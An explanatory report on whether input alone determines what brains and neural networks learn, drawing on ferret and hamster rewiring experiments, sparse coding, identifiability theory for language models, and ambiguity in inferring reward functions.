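# Rewired and substituted senses: how far input alone determines what a brain or a neural network learns

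## The question, the brain regions and the terms

A surgeon can redirect nerve fibres from a newborn ferret's eye into the pathway that normally carries sound. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the auditory cortex of such animals develops many of the properties of visual cortex. People who write about artificial intelligence cite the result because an artificial neural network is also shaped by its input. If input can turn part of the auditory cortex into something like a visual area, then perhaps training data determines what an AI system becomes, including its goals.

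That inference treats two claims as one. The weaker claim is that changing the input can change what a learner becomes, and the ferrets are good evidence for it. The stronger claim is that input alone determines what a learner becomes, so that any learners given the same input would end up the same. To support the stronger claim, writers cite the ferrets, studies of people born blind, and devices that turn pictures into sound or touch. How much any of this evidence shows depends on some anatomy and on exactly what each experiment held constant.

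### From eye and ear to cortex

The cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, has six layers of cells and is divided into areas with different functions. The primary visual cortex (V1) is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eye, and the primary auditory cortex (A1) is the first to receive signals from the ear. Both receive them through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals from the senses.

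Receptor cells in the retina, at the back of the eye, respond to light and pass signals to the retina's ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Most of these fibres run to a part of the thalamus called the lateral geniculate nucleus, which sends fibres on to V1 at the back of the brain (Hedges, 2022, *Visual System*). The auditory pathway has more stages. Signals travel from the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, through several relays in the brainstem and midbrain to another part of the thalamus, the medial geniculate nucleus, and then to A1 at the side of the brain (Gray, *Auditory System*).

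The ferret surgery uses this shared layout. It brings fibres from the eye to the medial geniculate, where fibres from the ear would normally arrive. A1 keeps its own tissue, and the fibres from the medial geniculate to A1 also stay as they were, as Sur (2015) stresses in *Cortical Development*. The surgery changes the pattern of electrical activity that those fibres carry.

Neuroscientists describe what A1 does with this input in terms of its single cells and their arrangement. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the sensory world that can change its firing. For a cell in V1, this is a small patch of the visual field. Many V1 cells also have orientation selectivity, meaning they fire most for a line at one angle and less as the line turns away from it. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered this by luck while showing slides to anaesthetised cats. As a slide went into the projector,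 its edge cast a line on the screen, and the neuron they were recording from began to fire.

A cortical map is an arrangement in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring receptors. The two that matter here are retinotopy in V1, where the map follows the retina, and tonotopy in A1, where it follows pitch (Jabaudon, 2017, *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits*). These maps are not to scale. According to Hedges, the fovea, the centre of gaze, covers about 1% of the visual field, but about half the neurons in V1 process its input.

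The two maps also differ in shape. The retina is a sheet, and V1 maps it in two dimensions. The cochlea sorts sound along a line, from high pitches at its base to low ones at its tip. Sur reports that a two-dimensional map of visual space forms in the A1 of rewired ferrets, which is informative because A1 normally maps only the single dimension of pitch. V1 also has an orientation map, the layout of preferred angles across its surface.

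### What reaches a learner, and what the learner brings

In this report, a representation is a pattern of activity in a brain or network that varies reliably with some feature of the input. Tuned cells and maps are examples. A V1 cell that fires for upright bars represents uprightness only in this sense.

Input statistics are the regularities in the signals a learner receives, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels in photographs to have similar brightness. For an AI system, these regularities come from the training distribution, the probability distribution that supplies its training examples. A language model's training distribution might be a mixture of web pages, books and computer code. The training signal is the error or reward that determines which changes a learner makes. Two networks trained on the same million photographs have different training signals if one receives an error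 when it misnames an object and the other when it fills in a blanked-out patch incorrectly.

A network's architecture is the layout of its units and connections, and its learning rule is the procedure that uses the training signal to change those connections. Its initialisation is the state of the connections before learning begins. These starting values are usually random, so two copies of the same design start out different.

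Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit its data equally well. Every learner needs some. Suppose, for example, that the data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The straight line y = x passes through both, as does every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1), for any number c. With c = 1, the curve is the parabola y = x². At x = 2 these curves give 2 + 2c, which can be any number. A learner that predicts 2 is relying on a preference for straight lines, because all these curves fit the two points equally well. More points would rule out many of these curves, but infinitely many others fit any finite set.

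In a brain, input is harder to separate from the learner. Waves of activity sweep across the retina before an animal's eyes open, and Jabaudon describes how they help to organise visual circuits. These waves are input to the cortex, but they come from the animal's own development rather than its surroundings. Someone who says that "input" shaped the cortex may therefore be describing something quite close to an inborn programme.

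### When activity matters, and how

The effect of an experience also depends on age. A critical period is a span of early life in which experience changes the brain more than it does later. Hubel and Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for six weeks. After they reopened it, the cats saw poorly with that eye for the rest of their lives. In V1, the stripes of cortex that served that eye had shrunk, and the stripes that served the open eye had spread.

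Hedges concludes from this that the stripes, which neuroscientists call ocular dominance columns, need visual experience to develop. Sur's review gives reasons to doubt this. Primates have the columns at birth, ferrets may form them before their eyes open, and closing both eyes of a kitten does not hold back the columns' development in the first three weeks. The kitten experiment shows that lopsided experience can distort the columns, but it doesn't show that experience builds them.

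Neuroscientists call activity instructive when its pattern shapes the circuit, and permissive when it only has to be present for the circuit to develop along its own lines. In Sur's example of an instructive effect, kittens grew up surrounded by stripes of a single orientation, and the columns of V1 that prefer that orientation expanded. Permissive activity is like water for a seed, which needs it to sprout but doesn't get its species from it. Sewing an eye shut is a poor way to distinguish the two effects, because it reduces the amount of activity as well as disrupting its pattern. A better experiment changes the pattern while keeping the amount the same.

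Roy, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An early phase of instructive plasticity*, found both kinds of effect in the visual cortex of young ferrets, only days apart. They showed the animals a striped pattern that jumped between eight positions in a scrambled order, such as 8, 3, 6, 2, 7, 4, 1, 5, instead of drifting smoothly from 1 to 8. In all four ferrets with no earlier visual experience, six hours of this made the neurons more selective for the scrambled sequence. The activity had instructed the cortex, even though the sequence was of no use to the animals. Eight other ferrets had already had between one and ten days of sight. Six of them showed no such gain, but in seven the neurons became more selective for the direction of ordinary smooth motion, as ferret neurons normally do at that age. In these animals the scrambled pattern permitted a development that was already under way. The contrast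 between the two groups is sharp, but it rests on only twelve animals.

Some brain circuits may develop without sensory input or neural activity. In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (2024), experimenters blocked both in a vertebrate for the first six days of its life. When they lifted the block, they found that its brain worked and was properly tuned.

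### Three strengths of the claim

The idea that data determines what a system learns comes in at least three strengths, and people slide between them easily.

The strongest position, the data-alone claim, is that the training distribution alone determines what a system learns. A blunt version comes from jbetker (2023), a developer of generative models at OpenAI, who writes in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". jbetker bases this on having observed, across many training runs, that image generators of quite different design end up producing the same images if they have enough weights and training time. The post gives no measurements. All the models were also trained to imitate their dataset, so the comparison varies the architecture but not the broad aim of training.

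A more guarded version is that the training distribution determines what is learned for a given architecture, training signal and learning rule. If this fixed-learner claim is true, a different design might learn something different, but changing only the random starting point would not affect the outcome.

In the weakest version, the training distribution is one large influence among several. Sur's remark about biological development, that "the environment always acts on a scaffold", fits this version. Hardly anyone would deny this claim, but the evidence for it is plentiful and easy to mistake for evidence for the two stronger versions.

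The differences between these claims matter in practice for AI. If the data-alone claim is true, a developer can control the result by controlling only the data. If the fixed-learner claim is true, what a developer knows about one training recipe may not hold for another. And if data is only one influence among several, two systems with the same recipe and data could still differ in important ways, so someone would have to examine each one.

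### Two cooks and two baskets

An influence test changes the input and keeps the learner the same to show whether the input matters. For example, a cook gets fish and rice on Monday and flour, eggs and milk on Tuesday, and makes different dinners. The cook is the same person, so the difference comes from the ingredients.

A sufficiency test keeps the input the same and changes the learner to show whether input alone determines the outcome. Suppose two cooks receive the same flour, eggs and milk, and one makes pancakes while the other makes noodles. The ingredients limited what they could make but did not determine it.

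Influence tests can support only the one-influence claim. All three claims predict that different baskets will lead to different dinners, so that result can't help us choose between them. A sufficiency test can do more, because it gives two cooks the same basket. If one clearly makes pancakes and the other noodles, the data-alone claim is refuted. If both make pancakes, the claim gains some support, and it gains more if the cooks are very different and their dishes are compared closely. The fixed-learner claim can be tested by giving the same cook the same basket on another evening or, for a neural network, by training it again on the same data from a new initialisation.

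The experiment by Roy and colleagues is a small-scale sufficiency test. The same six hours of scrambled stripes had different effects on ferret brains a few days apart in maturity, so those six hours alone did not determine the outcome. The experiment is weaker evidence about input over a whole lifetime, because the older ferrets had spent their extra days looking at things.

Comparing rewired A1 in ferrets with normal A1 is an influence test, because the same area receives different input, and the input clearly matters. Comparing rewired A1 with V1 comes close to a sufficiency test, and here Sharma and colleagues found similar tuning in single cells but a less orderly orientation map. Most of the retinal fibres that feed rewired A1 come from one class of ganglion cell, the W cells, while V1 gets its input from the X and Y cells, so the less orderly map could be due to either the auditory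 tissue or the different fibres. A1 and V1 are also both six-layered cortex in the same species, so even a perfect match between them would be little evidence about a learner with a different structure. Sharma and colleagues claim an instructive role for activity only "within limits".

### Representations and goals

These brain studies are almost entirely about representations: which lines a cell responds to most strongly, how those responses are arranged across the cortex, and whether a region responds to touch or to sound. The claim about AI usually covers goals too. Here, a goal is what a system's behaviour consistently brings about, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

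Knowing what a system represents does not reveal its goals. A fox and a rabbit may both have neurons that respond to a small shape moving through grass, and an observer could not tell from the tuning of those neurons which animal is about to run away. In Sur's account, behavioural experiments on the rewired ferrets show that the animals treat a light that reaches them by the new route as a light and not as a sound. The experiments tested what the ferrets perceive and did not examine whether rewiring had changed their goals, so an argument from the ferrets to the goals of an AI system needs other support for its claims about goals.

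## What input statistics can determine in theory

Theorists can test how much input determines more cleanly than surgeons can, because they can specify the whole learner and choose every signal it receives. Simple learning algorithms trained on natural signals develop much of what neuroscientists find in the early sensory areas. But there is a mathematical limit to what a learner can get from input, because some facts about how a signal arose leave no trace in it, however much of the signal the learner receives.

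### Edge detectors from photographs

Many V1 cells have a small receptive field, prefer a particular orientation, and respond best to detail of a particular size. Several groups had trained algorithms on photographs to try to reproduce these properties, but none had reproduced all three. Olshausen and Field (1996) described a method that does in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*.

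Their algorithm describes a small image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The patterns φᵢ, called basis functions, are shared by all images. The weights aᵢ change from one image to the next, and each corresponds to the activity of one neuron. Training looks for the patterns and weights that minimise a cost with two parts:

cost = Σ (image − reconstruction)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

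The sum of squares over all the pixels is the reconstruction error. The other part is a penalty on activity, where σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the penalty's weight. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and one other function, with similar results. Suppose S = |x| and σ = 1, and two units have activities of either (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71). The squared activities have the same sum in both cases, but the values of S add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. The penalty therefore favours a sparse code, in which a few units are active and the rest are nearly silent.

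Olshausen and Field started with 192 random patterns and trained them on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, most had become short edges and bars at various positions, angles and sizes. Their length was about 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times for receptive fields in animals' V1. They also covered a narrower range of spatial frequencies, 1.1 octaves compared with about 1.5.

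Edge-shaped patterns emerge because photographs contain many outlines, and each outline affects many pixels. A code with one unit per pixel would need many active units to describe an edge, while a code with edge-shaped patterns might need only one or two. Most patches contain few edges, so most of the edge units can stay inactive.

The choice of learner matters too. Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the directions in which data vary most, using only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Olshausen and Field show that on natural photographs it produces patterns that spread across the whole patch and mostly don't resemble anything in the cortex. It produces patterns that look the same from images with scrambled phases, which keep the pairwise correlations of photographs but have no edges. This comparison is a sufficiency test, and it shows that natural photographs turn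 the units of Olshausen and Field's algorithm into edge detectors, but not those of principal component analysis. Olshausen and Field also ran an influence test by training their algorithm on artificial images built from isolated pixels, gratings or small wavelets. Each time, it recovered the elements they had used. They conclude that preserving information and keeping the code sparse "alone are sufficient" to explain the main spatial properties of these V1 cells, but both objectives are part of the learner rather than the photographs.

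### The same algorithms for sight, sound and touch

Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, asked whether a single algorithm could account for sight, hearing and touch. They tested five algorithms: sparse coding, independent component analysis, K-means clustering and two kinds of neural network. They used outdoor photographs for sight and a mixture of speech and natural sounds for hearing. No suitable recordings of touch existed, so they dusted objects with white powder and asked volunteers wearing gloves to pick them up. The powder on the gloves showed where each object had touched the hand. They collected 1,248 grasps, with the types of grasp in the same proportions that macaques use.

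The results resembled the animal data, with some clear mismatches. The visual units matched macaque V1 in their length, shape and sharpness of tuning, but not in the fineness of detail they responded to best. The algorithms also did not produce the round receptive fields that some V1 cells have. The auditory units had about the right spread across pitch, but they responded best to slow changes in sound, while neurons in A1 respond best to an intermediate rate. Most touch units responded to part of a single finger, and receptive fields were larger on the palm, as they are in monkeys.

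Saxe and colleagues then simulated three experiments that had altered animals' experience. Kittens that wore goggles passing mainly one orientation developed more than the usual number of V1 cells for that orientation. Rats raised with a pulsing tone developed an enlarged region of A1 for its pitch. After surgeons joined two fingers in adult owl monkeys, some neurons came to respond to both. All five algorithms reproduced the main change in each case. These simulations are better evidence about learning within a lifetime than the ones with normal input, because evolution could not have adapted the animals to such unusual input. They still involved some tuning. For example, the kittens also had some normal vision, so the model had an adjustable parameter for the mixture of normal and altered images.

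All five algorithms gave qualitatively similar results, but this is weaker support for the data-alone claim than it seems, because Saxe and colleagues chose them partly for their shared ability to learn sparse codes. Principal component analysis again gave a different result, with patterns that typically stretched across several fingers. Saxe and colleagues also trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that best fitted the animal data. As a check, they tuned the settings on one sense and tested them on the other two, and the fit was only slightly worse. They found that natural input plus any of several sparse learning algorithms is enough to produce roughly the right receptive fields. They offer this as a possible explanation of the V1-like cells in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets.

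### What a mixture reveals about its sources

A quantity is identifiable if a learner could in principle recover it from unlimited data. Whether it is identifiable can depend on a detail such as the shape of a distribution, as a case with two sources and two sensors shows.

Let the sources s₁ and s₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The sensors record a rotated mixture of them:

x₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ
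x₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The learner sees only x₁ and x₂, and has to find the angle θ.

Suppose both sources are Gaussian, so each follows a bell curve. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), where s₁² + s₂² is the squared distance from the centre. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so a plot of the readings is the same round cloud for every θ. Collecting more readings would show the cloud in finer detail but wouldn't make the original axes any easier to find.

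If both sources are uniform, so that every value within a fixed range is equally likely, the plot is a square. Rotation tilts the square, and the positions of its corners show the angle. A learner can measure the tilt with the excess kurtosis, E[x⁴]/E[x²]² − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. For a uniform variable between −1 and 1, E[x²] is 1/3 and E[x⁴] is 1/5, so the excess kurtosis is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. Rescaling the variable to variance 1 doesn't change this. At angle θ, each sensor has an excess kurtosis of −1.2(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ), or −0.75 at 30 degrees and −0.6 at 45. The learner can turn its axes until the value returns to −1.2. It then has the sources, though their order and signs remain undetermined. The correlation between the sensors is zero at every angle, so a method that uses only pairwise correlations can't recover the angle.

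Independent component analysis generalises this trick. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that it works for linear mixtures, a result that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) call a milestone in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. But even in the uniform case, the learner has to assume that the sources are independent, because the data alone can't establish it. A square tilted by 45 degrees could also come from two unmixed sources that depend on each other, with the range of one shrinking as the other moves away from zero.

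If the mixing can also bend and stretch the signals, independence is in general no longer enough to identify the sources, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. For example, if two independent sources are uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each value to the Gaussian value of the same rank, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. If we then rotate the Gaussian pair by 45 degrees, which leaves its distribution unchanged, and convert back, we again get two independent uniform variables, but each now depends on both originals. The originals (0.9, 0.5) become (0.82, 0.82), and raising the second original to 0.6 changes both values, giving (0.77, 0.86).

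Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such disguises exist for any set of two or more independent sources with a probability density. They were challenging the idea that a network could learn a "disentangled" representation without labels, meaning one in which each coordinate follows one real factor, such as an object's colour or position. By their theorem, a representation that is disentangled on one account of the data is entangled on another account that predicts exactly the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models, and on average about 41% of the variation in disentanglement scores came from the random seed.

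The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right factors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give one set of fairly weak conditions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the process that turns them into images must roughly preserve distances. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and applied independent component analysis to the compressed code. This raised the average score for factor separation across four sets of images from 0.39 to 0.65, out of a possible 1.

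### When hypotheses predict the data equally well

Bayes' rule shows why more data can't break this kind of tie. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂:

odds after the data = odds before × P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the Gaussian sources were not rotated, and H₂ the hypothesis that they were rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose a learner initially considers H₁ nine times as likely as H₂. Each reading has the same probability under H₁ as under H₂, so it multiplies the odds by 1, and they stay at 9 to 1 however many readings the learner takes.

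Data can quickly overwhelm a prior when the hypotheses make different predictions. If each reading is on average 1.1 times as likely under H₂, a hundred readings multiply the odds in favour of H₂ by about 13,800. A learner that began with odds of 9 to 1 for H₁ would end with odds of about 1,500 to 1 for H₂. People who stress the power of data are right about cases like this one, which are often the cases they have in mind.

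The same tie can occur in training a neural network, even though networks don't generally calculate with Bayes' rule. If two solutions have equal error on every example, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. The choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the two sensors, since that doesn't require knowing the angle. It does matter when the solutions agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, like the curves that pass through the same two points but differ at others.

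### Language models with the same predictions

One can divide any network that answers questions into a representation and a head, the part that turns the representation into an answer. Doubling every number in the representation and halving the weights of a linear head leaves the answers unchanged. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) groups all pairs of representation and head that give the same answers, because ordinary supervised training can't distinguish them by their predictions. For language models, theorists can say quite precisely how much such pairs can differ.

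A typical language model computes a vector f(x) from the text so far and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, build on a theorem about two such models, with representations f and f′, that give exactly the same probabilities. Under a condition called diversity, f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A, so the two models have the same representation in different coordinates. Diversity means that the vectors f(x) and g(y) spread through every dimension of the representation space. The token vectors can easily do this in a model such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

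If two models both learned the true probabilities perfectly, their last layers would hold the same information in the same arrangement, up to a linear map. The models need vectors of the same length, but they can have different numbers of layers and different architectures, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) note in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. This is some of the best theoretical support for the claim that data alone determines what a network learns, at least for representations.

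Two language models whose predictions match almost, but not quite, perfectly can have unrelated representations. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of such models whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, can be as small as one likes. Language models train by reducing a loss closely tied to this divergence. As the researchers lengthened the token vectors in one pair, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the linear correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect match. This can happen because a model that is almost certain of the next token gives all the others tiny probabilities. Reordering those probabilities hardly affects the loss, but it can require a very different arrangement of vectors.

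The 2026 paper shows that if two models have similar logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) from which the probabilities are computed, then their representations must be nearly linearly related. A small divergence between the models' probabilities guarantees similar logits only when no token's probability is too small. If the smallest probability is τ, the mean squared difference between the logits can be as large as 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of one millionth would at best guarantee a mean squared difference below about 23, which is too loose a bound to show that the logits are similar.

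Real networks may do better than these worst cases. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that their inductive biases produce some of the similarity that the loss does not require. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, trained separately on the same data. The best linear map between the two copies' representations left an average error of about 13% of the width of the representation space.

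Nelson and colleagues call representations statistically identifiable if retraining the same model gives the same representations up to a simple transformation, which is the fixed-learner claim in mathematical form. Structural identifiability also requires the representations to match the real factors behind the data. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers with a theorem that assumes that training reaches the best possible loss, that the network's final outputs are identifiable, and that the later layers don't stretch or squash distances much. They acknowledge that this last condition is hard to test.

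All these theorems compare models on inputs from the training distribution. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested models on inputs outside it. They trained small language models on strings such as aabb and aaabbb, which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. Then they gave the models prompts such as abaa, which break the second rule. These prompts have zero probability in the training distribution, so the training loss is the same however a model continues them. Even so, the trained models matched the numbers of a's and b's in an average of 43.7% of cases over 20 seeds, while untrained models never did.

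Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias. They also gave some models extra training on helpful or misleading examples of such prompts. These models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but followed the matching rule at very different rates. The comparison shows that minimal loss on the original distribution is compatible with all of these behaviours. It doesn't show that identical training leads to different behaviour, because the extra examples changed the training data.

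Few prompts are strictly impossible in real text, but a very rare prompt has nearly the same effect as an impossible one. If a kind of prompt turns up once in a billion, and a model gives the right continuations a thousandth of their proper probability, the error adds only about 7 billionths to the KL divergence. Reizinger and colleagues use this insensitivity to rare prompts in a proof about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They take a simplified distribution of text that yields this ability and construct a model that matches it almost exactly but lacks the ability. The proof shows that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it.

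### Behaviour and the goals behind it

Similarly, an agent's behaviour does not uniquely determine its reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this function from what the agent does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of reward functions that would make a given behaviour optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because then no behaviour is better than any other. Ng and Russell added rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. One of them, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in all but a few situations. It is the same |x| penalty that can be used in sparse coding, and here too the designer supplies it.

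In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with unlimited data, and when it matters. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a hiker earns a coin for every metre climbed and pays one back for every metre descended. The hiker gains or loses the same number of coins on every route between the same two places, so the coins don't affect which route is best. Reward functions that differ only by this kind of bonus, called potential shaping, always have the same optimal behaviour.

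Other ambiguity is harmless only while the world stays the same. Suppose that opening a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability. One reward function gives 4 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 2 for either. Both make the door worth 2 on average, so an agent that maximises average reward behaves the same way under both. If the odds shift to 9 to 1 in favour of A, the door is worth 3.6 under the first function and still 2 under the second. An agent with the first function would then open the door rather than accept a guaranteed reward of 3, while an agent with the second would take the guaranteed reward.

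Those results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, since people often act against their own interests in systematic ways. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into actions. A woman who buys tea every morning may like tea and choose well, or hate tea and reliably choose what she likes least. Any reward function fits any behaviour if it is combined with the right planner, so watching her for longer wouldn't reveal whether she likes tea.

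Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra lines of code. The explanation that the woman hates tea is therefore almost as simple as the explanation that she loves it. In Bayesian terms, both fit the evidence equally well, and a prior based on simplicity barely separates them. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour. The argument is not conclusive, since simplicity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. It also concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, whereas an engineer who can inspect an AI system's weights and training has more evidence. But it explains why people, who read each other's wishes fairly well, must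 be relying on shared assumptions about how people think.

If a goal is what a system's behaviour consistently brings about, the tea-lover and the tea-hater have the same goal, because they would do the same thing in every situation. The ambiguity that matters for training is between goals that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. For example, a delivery robot might train in a building where the kitchen is always the warmest room. "Go to the kitchen" and "go to the warmest room" then lead to the same movements and earn the same reward on every run. If the robot's inductive bias favours the kitchen by 9 to 1, a million more runs in that building will leave the odds at 9 to 1. A single training day with a cold kitchen and a warm office could separate the two goals.

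## Redirecting the eye's nerves to the hearing pathway in ferrets and hamsters

Surgeons can redirect signals from one sense into brain tissue that normally serves another, then compare the result with the normal cortex for each sense. Angelucci (1996), in *Experimental Retinal Projections to The Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, a doctoral thesis from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces the method to experiments on newborn hamsters that Gerald Schneider published in 1973. Schneider destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many retinal fibres normally end, and cut some of the fibres that carry sound to the medial geniculate. Retinal fibres then grew into the medial geniculate. By 1981 Frost had also directed retinal fibres into the part of the hamster thalamus that relays touch.

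Sur and colleagues used the method in ferrets in 1988. Ferrets have a well-developed visual system, much like a cat's, but are born at an earlier stage of development than kittens, after about 41 days in the womb rather than 63. On the day after birth, the fibres from a ferret's thalamus are still in a layer beneath the cortex. An operation at that age can therefore change what these fibres carry before they connect with A1.

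### The operation

In the first ferret experiments, surgeons damaged both main targets of the retina, the superior colliculus and the lateral geniculate, and cut the main bundle of sound-carrying fibres. *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus* (Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues, 1997) describes a version that worked more reliably. One day after birth, the surgeons chill a pup until it is unconscious and open a small window in the soft bone at the back of its skull. They cut across the outer third of the midbrain, severing the main bundle that carries sound signals to the medial geniculate and the smaller bundles around it. Next they burn through the bridge between the two sides of the midbrain, which carries sound signals from the opposite side. They also destroy the superior colliculus, partly because its deep layers send fibres to the medial geniculate.

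After the operation, the medial geniculate has lost nearly all its usual input, and many retinal fibres have lost one of their usual targets. Schneider had proposed that both changes matter because a growing fibre tends to keep its total amount of branching and competes with other fibres for space. Angelucci found that the more completely the surgeons cut off the medial geniculate from its auditory input, the more retinal fibres entered it. Removing the lateral geniculate was neither necessary nor enough for this. Vacant space therefore seems to matter a great deal. But the standard operation always removed at least part of the superior colliculus, a usual target of retinal fibres, so these results don't fully separate Schneider's two factors.

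The fibres also grow into the lateral posterior nucleus, a visual part of the thalamus that normally gets much of its input from the superior colliculus. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, damage to a hamster's superior colliculus the day after birth increases the number of retinal synapses in the lateral posterior nucleus fourfold.

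The fibres from the medial geniculate to A1, which the surgery leaves intact, normally fan out widely. Fibres from a single spot in the medial geniculate reach at least two auditory areas, where they end in patches that line up along bands of equal pitch. Angelucci's preliminary data suggest that the fibres fan out similarly in rewired ferrets. If A1 still develops differently, the most likely cause is the activity the fibres carry. Unlike cortex deprived by a closed eye, rewired A1 receives plenty of activity, in a pattern that comes from the eye.

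The isolation is imperfect. In 1990, Pallas, Roe and Sur reported that A1 in rewired ferrets receives new inputs from the region of the lateral posterior nucleus. Retinal fibres also invade that nucleus, so some visual signals may reach A1 by a second route.

### What the thalamus imposes on the fibres

Fibre endings in the thalamus are an early test of how much depends on the tissue. In a normal ferret, fibres from the two eyes end in separate layers of the lateral geniculate. To see how they are arranged in the medial geniculate, Angelucci and colleagues injected tracers into the eyes of 33 rewired ferrets of different ages and four normal ones. Fibres from the two eyes overlapped at first and then separated, on about the same schedule as in the lateral geniculate. But the medial geniculate did not form layers to suit its new input. The fibres ended in scattered clusters, which matched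 the size, shape and orientation of the branches on which its cells receive signals.

This is close to a test of whether retinal input alone is sufficient, and the result is mixed. The fibres separated by eye in two quite different tissues, so this separation seems to come from the fibres themselves. The layers appeared only in the lateral geniculate, which suggests that they depend on something in that tissue.

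Other experiments from the same period also gave mixed results. Using an electron microscope, Campbell and Frost found that retinal synapses in the hearing and touch regions of the hamster thalamus resembled the synapses that normally form there. Pallas and colleagues found that single retinal fibres in the ferret's medial geniculate branched much like retinal fibres elsewhere, and unlike the fibres that normally carry auditory signals there.

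### Orientation tuning in auditory cortex

In the 1988 experiments, light flashes, or a weak current applied where the two optic nerves meet, made cells fire in both the medial geniculate and A1. *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) reported more detailed recordings. Some A1 cells preferred lines at one angle or movement in one direction, and some responded to both eyes. Cells in the medial geniculate, which supply A1, had round receptive fields and no preference for angle or direction, and each responded to only one eye. The selectivity must therefore arise after the medial geniculate, most likely in the auditory cortex.

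Sharma and colleagues then asked how closely this cortex resembles V1. They used 17 adult ferrets, six of them rewired. Their main method was optical imaging. Active cortex reflects slightly less light, so a camera can show which patches respond when the animal looks at stripes of a given angle. In the A1 of two normal ferrets, stripes produced no visible response at any width or speed. In the A1 of four rewired ferrets, each angle activated its own set of patches, and the signal was about as strong as in the V1 of three normal ferrets.

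Sharma and colleagues combined the responses to different angles into a map of the preferred angle at each point. In V1, such maps contain pinwheels, points around which the preferred angles are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. The rewired A1 also had pinwheels, but only 1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in V1. Its patches of similar preferred angle were larger and less regularly spaced than those in V1, which recur about every three quarters of a millimetre. Measurement noise did not cause this disorder, because the maps of rewired A1 were as repeatable as those of V1. When the researchers built separate maps from alternate blocks of trials, the preferred angle at a given point differed by an average of 8.5 degrees in rewired A1 and 8.6 degrees in V1.

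Tuning was nearly as sharp in rewired A1 as in V1. Sharma and colleagues recorded with electrodes from 42 cells in rewired A1 and 48 in V1. The cells fired at similar average rates, about 14 spikes a second, and the strength of their preference for one angle or one direction of movement did not differ detectably between the areas. The same was true of 31 cells in the anterior auditory field, a neighbouring area that receives signals from both A1 and the auditory thalamus. With so few animals, the researchers could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

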